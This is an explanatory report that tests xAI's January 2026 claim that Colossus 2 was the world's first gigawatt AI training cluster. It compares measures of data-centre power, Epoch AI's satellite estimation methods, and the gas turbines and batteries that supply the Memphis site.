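# The first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster: xAI's January 2026 claim for Colossus 2 and its rivals

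## The January 2026 claim and the terms needed to test it

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that a supercomputer called Colossus 2 "is now operational". He described it as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and added, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that houses specialised chips for building artificial intelligence (AI) models. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use equal to one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Tom's Hardware, the research group Epoch AI replied two days later that the site would probably not reach one gigawatt until May.

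### xAI and its Memphis sites

Colossus 2 belonged to xAI, a company that Musk founded in 2023. xAI's main product is Grok, a family of large language models, which learn patterns from huge quantities of text and generate new text. These models need computing power for training, which sets a model's internal numbers by running data through thousands of chips at once, and for inference, which then answers users' requests. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which xAI buys from Nvidia.

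The company's earlier site, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, credited xAI with building it in 122 days. They counted roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips there, plus about 30,000 newer GB200s, and put the site's power at about 300 MW.

Work on Colossus 2 began on 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a warehouse of nearly a million square feet in the same city, according to The Decoder. That July Musk announced a first batch of 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips for it in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduced. On 30 December he wrote that xAI had bought a third building, which would bring the company's capacity to almost 2 GW. The building adjoins Colossus 2 but is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to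 Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) described Colossus 2 that day as still under construction, eighteen days before the January post.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, uses the name "COLOSSUS II" for data centres in both Memphis and Southaven. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed in May 2026 to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceX itself among the newer site's users.

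### How the claim spread

Musk had used almost the same words eight months earlier. "Colossus 2 will be the first Gigawatt AI training supercluster", he wrote in a post that Benzinga's *Elon Musk Touts xAI's Colossus 2 As First Gigawatt AI Supercluster* (2025) covered on 20 May 2025. Samuel Hardiman of The Daily Memphian, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power*, reported that customers of the city's utility use 1,700 to 1,800 MW in winter and that their highest demand ever was about 3,500 MW. One gigawatt would equal more than half of the normal winter load. By September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues were calling Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in their headline, although the site was unfinished and xAI had reportedly installed only about 200 MW of cooling.

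Some outlets then repeated the January post as fact. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported that the cluster had crossed "the 1-GW barrier" and already exceeded San Francisco's peak electricity demand. On 18 January Anna Tkachenko, in *Musk's company is the first in the world*, an article for the Ukrainian outlet Komersant, described the gigawatt of electricity as a gigawatt "of computing power". She also attributed to Epoch AI the finding that xAI had reached a gigawatt first, one day before Epoch AI publicly disputed it. Her article gave a reason to doubt the claim, because the seven 35 MW gas turbines it described as supporting the facility total only 245 MW.

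### Four words to test

The claim rests on the words "operational", "training cluster", "first" and "gigawatt", and each has a loose reading and a strict one.

"Operational" is the easiest term to satisfy, because a data centre is in operation as soon as some of its chips are running. Epoch AI dates the first large group of chips at Colossus 2 to October 2025, so on that reading the site had been operational for about three months when Musk posted. Musk did not say outright that a full gigawatt of equipment was running on 17 January, but he promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April, which makes little sense unless the starting point was about 1 GW. The press took it that way. Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached it, so its dates are, if anything, too early.

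In the strict sense, a "training cluster" is a coherent cluster, a set of chips with network links fast enough for all of them to work on a single training run. SpaceX's share prospectus uses a looser definition, an integrated system for "training and running advanced AI models", which includes inference. A large site need not meet the strict definition. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators can run many workloads side by side in one data centre or divide it among several users.

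Calling a site "first" requires a date for every rival on the same measure, and the gaps between those dates may be small. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, would cross one gigawatt in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. A one-month shift in either date could reverse that order. The public evidence is also too incomplete to support the words "in the world". Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its database, which consists mostly of American sites, covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

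The last of the four terms, "gigawatt", is the hardest because electricity passes through several stages on its way to a chip and can be measured at each one.

### From the power plant to the chip

On the supply side, the generators' nameplate capacity is the maximum output their maker rates them for. An operator can rely on less than this because some units serve as spares, others are down for maintenance, and gas turbines lose output in hot weather. Power from generators that feed a site directly, without using the public grid, is called behind-the-meter power. Grid supply is measured separately as firm power, the amount a utility commits to deliver at all times, which may be far less than the company has requested. Cleanview estimated that in mid-May 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.3 GW of generating capacity from 59 turbines and no utility power.

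Facility power is the maximum power a data centre can draw, including its computers, cooling equipment, lighting, and the losses in transformers and power supplies. Engineers who describe a "100 MW data centre" often mean this figure, but not always.

Cooling capacity, also measured in megawatts, is the rate at which a site's equipment can remove heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so a site with too little cooling cannot run all its chips at full power, even if it has enough electricity. Epoch AI explains that cooling capacity normally lies between the power of the computing hardware and total facility power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

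IT (information technology) power is the capacity needed for the computing hardware, including the servers, the switches that connect them and the machines that manage them. It excludes the cooling system. GPU server power covers only the servers that hold the AI chips, including their ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, but not the switches between servers. The narrowest measure is the power of the GPUs alone.

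A company, an analyst and a utility could each give a different but correct power figure for the same chips, as the first cluster at Colossus 2 shows. In its prospectus, SpaceX described that cluster as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". SpaceX's glossary doesn't define the phrase, but Epoch AI takes it to mean GPU server power. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. With its usual allowance for cooling and losses, the cluster would need about 335 MW of facility power.

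All of these are capacities, meaning the most that the equipment can produce, remove or use. According to Epoch AI, the data centres it tracks typically consume 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with one gigawatt of capacity would then average 600 to 800 MW. Comparisons with cities often confuse capacity with average use. Teslarati compared Colossus 2's claimed capacity with San Francisco's peak demand, and both of those are maximums. But the often-cited figure of about 800 MW for San Diego is an average, so a data centre with 800 MW of capacity will usually consume less than the city does.

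### Converting one gigawatt into another

The link between facility power and IT power is a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

facility power = IT power × PUE

A perfect data centre, with no cooling load and no losses, would have a PUE of 1. At a PUE of 1.4, a facility that can draw 1 GW in total supports 1,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714 MW, of IT power, and the remaining 286 MW goes to cooling, lighting and losses. A site with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.4 GW in total. The owner of either site could call it a gigawatt data centre, although the second is 40% larger.

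Epoch AI has worked out similar ratios for the inner layers, mainly from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. IT power is 1.14 times server power, and server power is 1.53 times GPU power. Multiplying these ratios by a PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 41% of the power the facility can draw. The table applies these ratios to three sites, each with one gigawatt by a different measure.

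| Where the 1 GW is measured | Facility power | IT power | GPU server power | GPUs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 714 MW | 627 MW | 410 MW |
| IT power | 1,400 MW | 1,000 MW | 877 MW | 573 MW |
| GPU server power | 1,596 MW | 1,140 MW | 1,000 MW | 654 MW |

The PUE is the weak point in these conversions because companies seldom publish it for a single site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, IT equipment accounts for roughly half or more of electricity demand across American data centres of all kinds. A share of one half would mean a PUE of 2. Large modern sites have lower PUEs. Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. It bases the higher value on two industry figures, an average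 of 1.44 for data centres of at least 30 MW and a typical 1.35 for rented space with Nvidia chips. A 1 GW facility supports 833 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 and 714 MW at 1.4.

Companies usually report average PUE, which is the energy a facility used over a year divided by the energy its computers used. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Calculating capacity requires peak PUE, the ratio when everything is running at its limit. Epoch AI expects this to be slightly higher than the average because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Dividing a site's total power by its published annual PUE therefore tends to overstate how much computing hardware it can run.

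### Why equal power does not mean equal computing

Megawatts are a poor guide to how much computing a site can do, since newer chips do more with each watt. Analysts therefore convert a site's mix of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak performance. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. It chose 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use it.

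Epoch AI's estimates for January 2026 give xAI's two Memphis sites nearly the same computing capacity. Colossus 1, with mostly older chips, had 276,000 H100e on 340 MW of IT power, and Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100e on 239 MW. The newer site could do the same amount of computing with about 30% less power, so a gigawatt of its chips would provide over 40% more computing capacity than a gigawatt of the chips at Colossus 1. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

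Chip counts are also ambiguous. A GB200 is a module containing two B200 GPUs, so "550,000 GB200s" could mean 1.1 million GPUs, although Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs. Totals in H100e also depend on how they are calculated. When xAI (2026) announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January 2026, it said Colossus 1 and 2 together had "over one million H100 GPU equivalents" at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to about 554,000. xAI gave no formula for its figure, and the total depends on the number format used to compare chips, so the gap might reflect the method, the number of chips installed or both.

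### How two honest speakers can disagree

By November 2026, people who agreed about the hardware at Colossus 2 could still disagree about whether it was a gigawatt site, depending on whether they counted IT power or facility power. Epoch AI then put its IT power at about 946 MW, just under a gigawatt. At a PUE of 1.4, that corresponds to about 1,324 MW of facility power.

The choice of measure can also change the order of the sites. Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's IT power at 1,037 MW in the same month, which made Amazon's campus the larger of the two. At the default PUE of 1.2 for a company like Amazon, New Carlisle's facility power would be about 1,244 MW, less than the figure for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 ranks higher by facility power because it is less efficient and needs more electricity to run its computers. Epoch AI has used both measures. Its November 2025 forecasts dated each site's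 first gigawatt by facility power, while its ranking a year later used IT power, so the dates in the forecasts and the figures in the ranking are not directly comparable.

Colossus 2 has since passed a gigawatt in both IT and facility power. On 6 December 2026 the Chinese outlet TMTPost, in *Musk: Colossus 2's IT power capacity will double in about 30 days*, gave its IT power as 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for January was 239 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, facility power would have been about 335 MW, so the difference between the two measures is too small to account for the rest of Musk's gigawatt.

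## How outside researchers estimate a data centre's power

Most of the power figures for Colossus 2 and its rivals come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025 and has since grown to 96 sites in several countries. Satellite images show a building's cooling equipment, which limits how much hardware the building can run, but they don't show the chips inside or how much electricity they use.

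### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media and then looks for the address. The search sometimes turns up other sites, as when its researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about. When they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

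From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation (the yard of electrical equipment that connects a site to the grid). Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

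Researchers can also estimate a site's power from its air-quality permit, which normally lists the number and size of the backup generators. Owners often install enough of them to carry the site's full load. This method is less reliable than it used to be, because the largest AI sites increasingly have far less backup power than they need at their peak.

### From fans to megawatts

The researchers next identify the type of cooling equipment, since machines that look alike from above can remove very different amounts of heat. An air-cooled chiller is a boxy refrigeration unit with a grid of small fans. A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes of warm fluid, without refrigeration. Cooling towers evaporate water and have much larger fans.

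Epoch AI counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space that a unit takes up. It converts these measurements into cooling capacity with a statistical formula that it fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. For a chiller, the formula depends on the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula. Two more calculations then give the power of the site:

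IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead factor corrects for heat that does not come from the computers. Photographs do not show the peak PUE, so Epoch AI usually uses its defaults of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Peak PUE tends to be higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling, which removes heat more efficiently.

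Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, in March 2026 were 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. When the ratio is the default, the facility figure is the IT estimate multiplied by an assumption, so it adds no new evidence about the site.

### Counting chips instead

If a company discloses how many chips it has installed and of what type, Epoch AI can skip the cooling equipment:

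IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment. It based this figure on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 GPUs, and applies it to every type of chip. Epoch AI can use this method less often than the cooling method, but trusts it more because manufacturers publish the power that a chip needs, whereas the heat a chiller removes depends on how hard the operator runs it. The estimate still depends on the accuracy of the company's chip count, and a count of chips ordered would overstate the power of the chips installed.

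Most sites have no such chip count, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power instead. It guesses the type of chip from what the owner acquired about three months earlier, then divides the estimated IT power by the power each chip needs. Any error in the power estimate carries over into the chip totals for those sites, so the totals cannot be used to check that estimate.

### A worked example from Colossus 2

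Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in an image from 8 September 2025 and judged that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 on 22 August and also estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling, which they thought was enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. If the 200 MW means IT power, the default PUE of 1.4 gives 280 MW of facility power.

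The chip method gives a higher figure than the cooling method. The 210 MW in SpaceX's share prospectus works out at 1.9 kilowatts per processor, which leads to Epoch AI's estimate of 239 MW of IT power. The September cooling estimate was 84% of that. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because Epoch AI found that the cooling equipment shown in a 19 October image was consistent with the larger figure.

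Despite the chillers, Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity at the site on 8 September. The power plant across the state line had several gas turbines, but they were not yet fully connected. In an image from 19 October, the turbines looked connected and there was little construction around them. Epoch AI based its October date for the first cluster on that image, and Musk's posts support the timing.

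### When a building counts as operational

By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the researchers wait until they see evidence of it. They also adjust the date for individual buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one building in Nebraska started operating six months after its roof was finished and the next after eight months, when the cooling towers had only just been completed.

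Some images give more direct evidence. Satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different instant, so a turning fan leaves a coloured smear. In *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI uses these smears along with parked cars and the water vapour above cooling towers. In March 2026 one building there had a crane over it and no visible vapour, so Epoch AI left it out of the total until May, when fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A few moving fans are not enough for Epoch AI to count a site as drawing power, and *Meta Huntsville* lists its site at 0 MW despite smears on a small number of fans.

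The dates are only as precise as the images allow. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic. Epoch AI has no entry for Colossus 2 between 13 January 2026, four days before Musk's post, and 6 April. Its estimate of IT power rose from 239 to 490 MW over that gap, and the new chips could have started up at any point in those twelve weeks. A campus may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time an image shows that it has passed 1 GW.

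Company statements can also leave doubt about when a site began operating, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others wait until the chips are running.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives a factor of 1.4 as its usual margin of error, so an IT power estimate of 500 MW implies a range of about 357 to 700 MW. Roughly one estimate in five would be off by more than this factor.

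The cooling formula is a large source of error. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the predicted figure, depending on fan speed and other settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results probably overstate the formula's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors.

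One check comes from Google's Omaha site, where a building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The formula gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Yet Epoch AI puts the IT power of each operating building there at only 79 MW. Lighting and power supplies could hardly explain so large a gap, though spare towers might explain part of it. The permit confirms the conversion from fans to cooling capacity, but it cannot be used to check the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power.

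Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip calculations. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Researchers can have a good figure for each building and still get the total wrong if they misjudge how many buildings are running. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on 28 October 2026 Epoch raised its estimate of Abilene's IT power from 421 to 618 MW, and logged the change as a revision, not as new construction. The extra 197 MW is close to the 206 MW Epoch had earlier assigned to two buildings there, so Epoch had probably decided that two more were in use. If the new figure is right, the old one was too low by almost a third.

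### Sites that suit the method badly

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans on the outside, even though one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling formula does not cover these buildings, so Epoch has to rely on other evidence. This could matter for the comparison with Colossus 2, because Amazon's New Carlisle campus is one of Colossus 2's closest rivals.

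Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 GW. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind would be harder to notice.

Sites below about 100 MW are hard to find because they attract less news coverage and some are in ordinary commercial buildings with none of the usual equipment visible.

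### A second view of satellite evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images more useful for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. Its author had helped to analyse and label images for Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check.

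Its first case is a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and images from that month are consistent with this. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only around August. Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

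In the second case, Colossus 1, the author estimated that one substation could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as another that the Memphis utility had labelled as 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported the estimate, although the labelled substation was delivering 142 MW. The image showed only the equipment's size, so the capacity estimate depended on the utility's label.

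The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 340 MW. Cooling estimates with such a wide range could not show whether a site was slightly above or below a gigawatt, but they could rule out a gigawatt at a site with cooling for only a quarter of that.

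The study also includes an objection from researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they consume. The author accepts that no image can show the chips, but defends using imagery to estimate capacity broadly.

### Heat and exhaust as signs of use

A thermal image may show how much heat a chiller is removing, which an ordinary photograph does not. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, says its image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas showed which parts were active.

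Exhaust gases are another sign of activity at sites that burn their own fuel. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) looked for pollution from the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so they combined two weeks of observations at a time, rotating each one so that the wind pointed in the same direction. They then subtracted the pollution already present before the turbines arrived. When they checked the method against emissions monitors at seven other power plants, the satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, and they corrected for this.

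Researchers first detected a plume of nitrogen oxides in December 2025, with emissions of 530 kilograms per hour, give or take 220. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines on site, which suggests that only some of them were running. Counting turbines or chillers cannot provide this evidence of actual use.

The plume does not give the plant's output in megawatts, however. Gauld and colleagues calculated emissions of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour by dividing the pollution by the turbines' installed capacity, not by the electricity they generated. Working back from that figure would only return the installed capacity. TEMPO also misses small sources. It could not have detected the 47 kilograms per hour the researchers expected from the 41 turbines with pollution controls that Mississippi approved in March 2026. A few turbines could have been running in October 2025 without producing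 a plume TEMPO could detect, so the December detection does not contradict Epoch AI's earlier date for the first cluster.

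## The electricity supply at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, the power plant for Colossus 2 had 27 gas turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of about 495 to 566 MW, and nine of them may not have been ready to run. The site drew almost nothing from the public grid. Its supply was therefore under a gigawatt, so Musk's claim does not hold even if "gigawatt" meant the electricity supply alone. That reading is the easiest to defend, because a company can install generators before it has chips to use them. The site's generating capacity passed a gigawatt at some point between early February and mid-May.

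### From Southaven to Memphis

The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power station that xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought in July 2025. They burn natural gas to drive generators. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, only a small domestic gas line serves the data centre in Memphis, so xAI could not easily have built a large gas plant beside it. The Greater Memphis Chamber had also said in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in Memphis, and SemiAnalysis saw the Southaven plant as xAI's way around opposition in Tennessee.

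Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity across the state line. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by Measured AI, a substation on a neighbouring plot in Memphis distributes it, and transformers at the data centre lower the voltage for the equipment inside. Batteries connect to the same medium-voltage network. The Southaven plant also supplies xAI's third building, across the road from Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 does not receive all of the plant's output.

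### What the batteries add

The batteries are Megapacks, container-sized lithium-ion units made by Tesla. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (November 2025) reported that xAI was installing more than $375 million worth of them at the site.

The batteries' main job is to smooth the load. During training, thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together, and Musk has described the result as shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings that fast can disturb a generator's frequency and make it vibrate. The batteries discharge when demand jumps and recharge when it falls, so the load on the turbines is steadier. Measured AI credits Megapacks with removing more than 70% of the variation. The batteries can also keep the computers running for a while if a turbine fails.

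The batteries store energy from the turbines and lose some of it in the process. According to Measured AI, one Megapack can deliver roughly 2 MW and store just over 3.9 MWh, enough for about two hours at full output. With 500 MW of turbines and 250 Megapacks, a data centre could draw a gigawatt for only about two hours. The turbines would then have to recharge the batteries while also supplying the computers. A large training run lasts for weeks, so it needs generators that can supply its average load.

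The same limit applies to the much larger battery fleet that followed. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026, and SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 that November. If each could deliver 2 MW, the 1,377 units could together supply about 2.75 GW, but only for about two hours.

### How much was installed in January 2026

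The most detailed record of the plant comes from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation that was preparing to sue xAI over air pollution. Its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), dated 13 February, draws on emails between xAI's consultant and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator. The NAACP opposes the plant, but the turbine counts come from xAI's own consultant and match aerial photographs.

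By 31 October 2025 the site had 18 turbines: ten TM2500s, seven SMT-130s and one M35. The consultant had told the regulator in September that a TM2500 produced 25 MW, an SMT-130 16.5 MW and an M35 35 MW, which gives a total of 400.5 MW. In November the consultant supplied lower ratings, which reduced the total to 354 MW.

Nine more turbines arrived in December. News From The States cites the regulator's count of 27 as of 18 December, and the NAACP's image from 9 February also shows 27. Musk posted on 17 January, between those dates, so there were very probably 27 turbines at the time. The NAACP puts their combined capacity at 495 MW or more. At the consultant's higher ratings, the 14 SMT-130s, 12 TM2500s and one M35 would total 566 MW.

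It is less clear how many of the 27 turbines could run. On 11 December the consultant told the regulator that the first 18 were operational and that the other nine would stay off until they had pollution controls. The regulator later said that the turbines had such controls, which would suggest that all 27 were ready, but the NAACP disputed this in March. In its April complaint, the NAACP (2026) nonetheless alleged that xAI had started all 27 by the end of December. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* includes thermal drone footage of turbines running in late January.

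The usable capacity in mid-January was therefore between 354 MW and 566 MW. Even the higher figure is little more than half a gigawatt. The lower figure assumes that only the first 18 turbines worked and that the lower ratings were right. It is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the chips then installed needed about 335 MW of facility power. Actual output could be much lower than capacity. A thermal image from 31 October showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, and those nine could have produced at most about 183 MW.

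Cleanview's timeline differs on one detail. It lists seven Titan 350s, a 35 MW model, as operating at Southaven in September 2025. This matches the seven 35 MW turbines in Anna Tkachenko's article. The consultant's inventory has no Titan 350s but has seven 16.5 MW SMT-130s from the same manufacturer, so someone may have mistaken one model for the other.

No other source made up the difference. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, supplied the site with only about 0.5 MW for general use, according to Measured AI. xAI planned a permanent power plant of more than a gigawatt, but its permit was still a draft, which Mississippi published for public comment on 16 January, the day before Musk's post. Five days later, Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk's xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) still described what the plant could generate "if built".

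### When the turbines passed a gigawatt

Cleanview counted 59 turbines, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW, in satellite images taken on 13 May 2026. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit knew of 33 turbines when they filed it in April. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* gives the regulator's May figure as 46, while an expert working for the plaintiffs found 57 on 15 May. In a June declaration, the defendants also put the number at 59 and said a 60th was on its way.

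The expert's inventory also makes the capacity figure plausible. It lists 14 SMT-130s, 27 TM2500s, one M35, three Jereh JT35s and 12 Mitsubishi FT8s. Without the Mitsubishi units, the other 45 machines would produce 1,046 MW at the consultant's higher ratings, assuming the JT35s are rated like the M35 because they use the same engine. The 12 Mitsubishi units would need to supply only about 21 MW each to bring the total to 1.3 GW.

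According to these counts, nameplate supply first reached one gigawatt between 9 February and 13 May. Cleanview estimates that 19 turbines with a combined capacity of about 500 MW arrived between March and May. Adding them to the January fleet gives 46 turbines and roughly 995 MW, so the plant probably reached a gigawatt at about the fleet size the regulator reported in May. This timing is close to the month Epoch AI had predicted in its reply to Musk.

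### Allowing for spares and maintenance

The plant's dependable supply was below its nameplate capacity, and spares are especially important at a site without backup power from a utility.

Suppose that a tenth of the capacity is down for maintenance at any time and that the operator holds another tenth in reserve. Then

dependable supply = nameplate capacity × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = nameplate capacity × 0.8

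The two shares are illustrative. xAI has its own maintenance schedule, and hot weather would reduce output further.

| Turbines | Nameplate capacity | Dependable supply at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First 18, operational in December 2025 | 354–400.5 MW | 283–320 MW |
| All 27 on site in January 2026 | 495–566 MW | 396–453 MW |
| 59 on site in mid-May 2026 | about 1,300 MW | about 1,040 MW |
| 41 permanent units in the March 2026 permit | about 1,240 MW | about 992 MW |

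With this allowance, the mobile fleet could just about supply a dependable gigawatt by mid-May, but the permanent plant would fall slightly short. At a PUE of 1.4, the 1,040 MW available in May would support 743 MW of IT power.

In June, Epoch AI gave a higher estimate, that the plant could support about 900 MW of IT power. At the same PUE, that would take 1,260 MW, nearly all of the capacity Cleanview had counted a month earlier. But SpaceX was still adding turbines, and if the data center ran at the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical, average demand would be 756 to 1,008 MW. The turbines could meet that with some units out of service, and the batteries could cover short peaks.

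### Permits for two sets of turbines

All the turbines counted so far at Southaven are mobile units on trailers. In a letter of 29 July 2025, Mississippi's regulator agreed with xAI that they needed no air permit, provided each one stayed on its trailer and left the site within 12 months. The regulator did not cap the number of turbines, and in May 2026 it told Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to give notice when it added more (*State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, 2026).

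The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on turbines on 15 January 2026, two days before Musk's post. Floodlight reported that xAI was breaking federal rules by continuing to run the turbines. A spokesperson for the state regulator disagreed, saying in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that the EPA rule did not change the exemption under Mississippi's regulations.

The permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 covers different equipment. It allows 41 permanent generators at the same site: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW, or about 1,240 MW in all. The company said the permit was "unlocking 1.2GW of self-generating power capacity" (quoted in Oladimeji, 2026), but Cleanview found that none of the 41 generators were in place in mid-May. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit in April. Mississippi has since upheld it, according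 to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

The permanent generators are meant to replace the mobile ones, so adding the two totals would overstate the plant's future capacity. By 30 July 2026 there were 69 mobile turbines. On that day the regulator announced an order under which SpaceX would start retiring them on 18 August, retire most by April 2027 and switch off the last by 14 July 2027. SpaceX had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying the permanent units. The regulator let 13 turbines stay beyond their original 12 months, three of them for up to five months longer.

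Capacity will fall as the mobile units leave if the permanent ones are late, and it could fall even if they arrive on time. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis projected a shortfall of more than 300 MW when the mobile turbines retire. A rough calculation gives a similar gap. At the average of 22 MW per turbine implied by Cleanview's May figures, 69 mobile units would have a capacity of about 1,520 MW, 280 MW more than the permanent plant.

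SpaceX has ordered more equipment, which will count as supply only once it is running. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the company plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile units. Cleanview also lists an order for five much larger turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility.

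### The Clean Air Act suit

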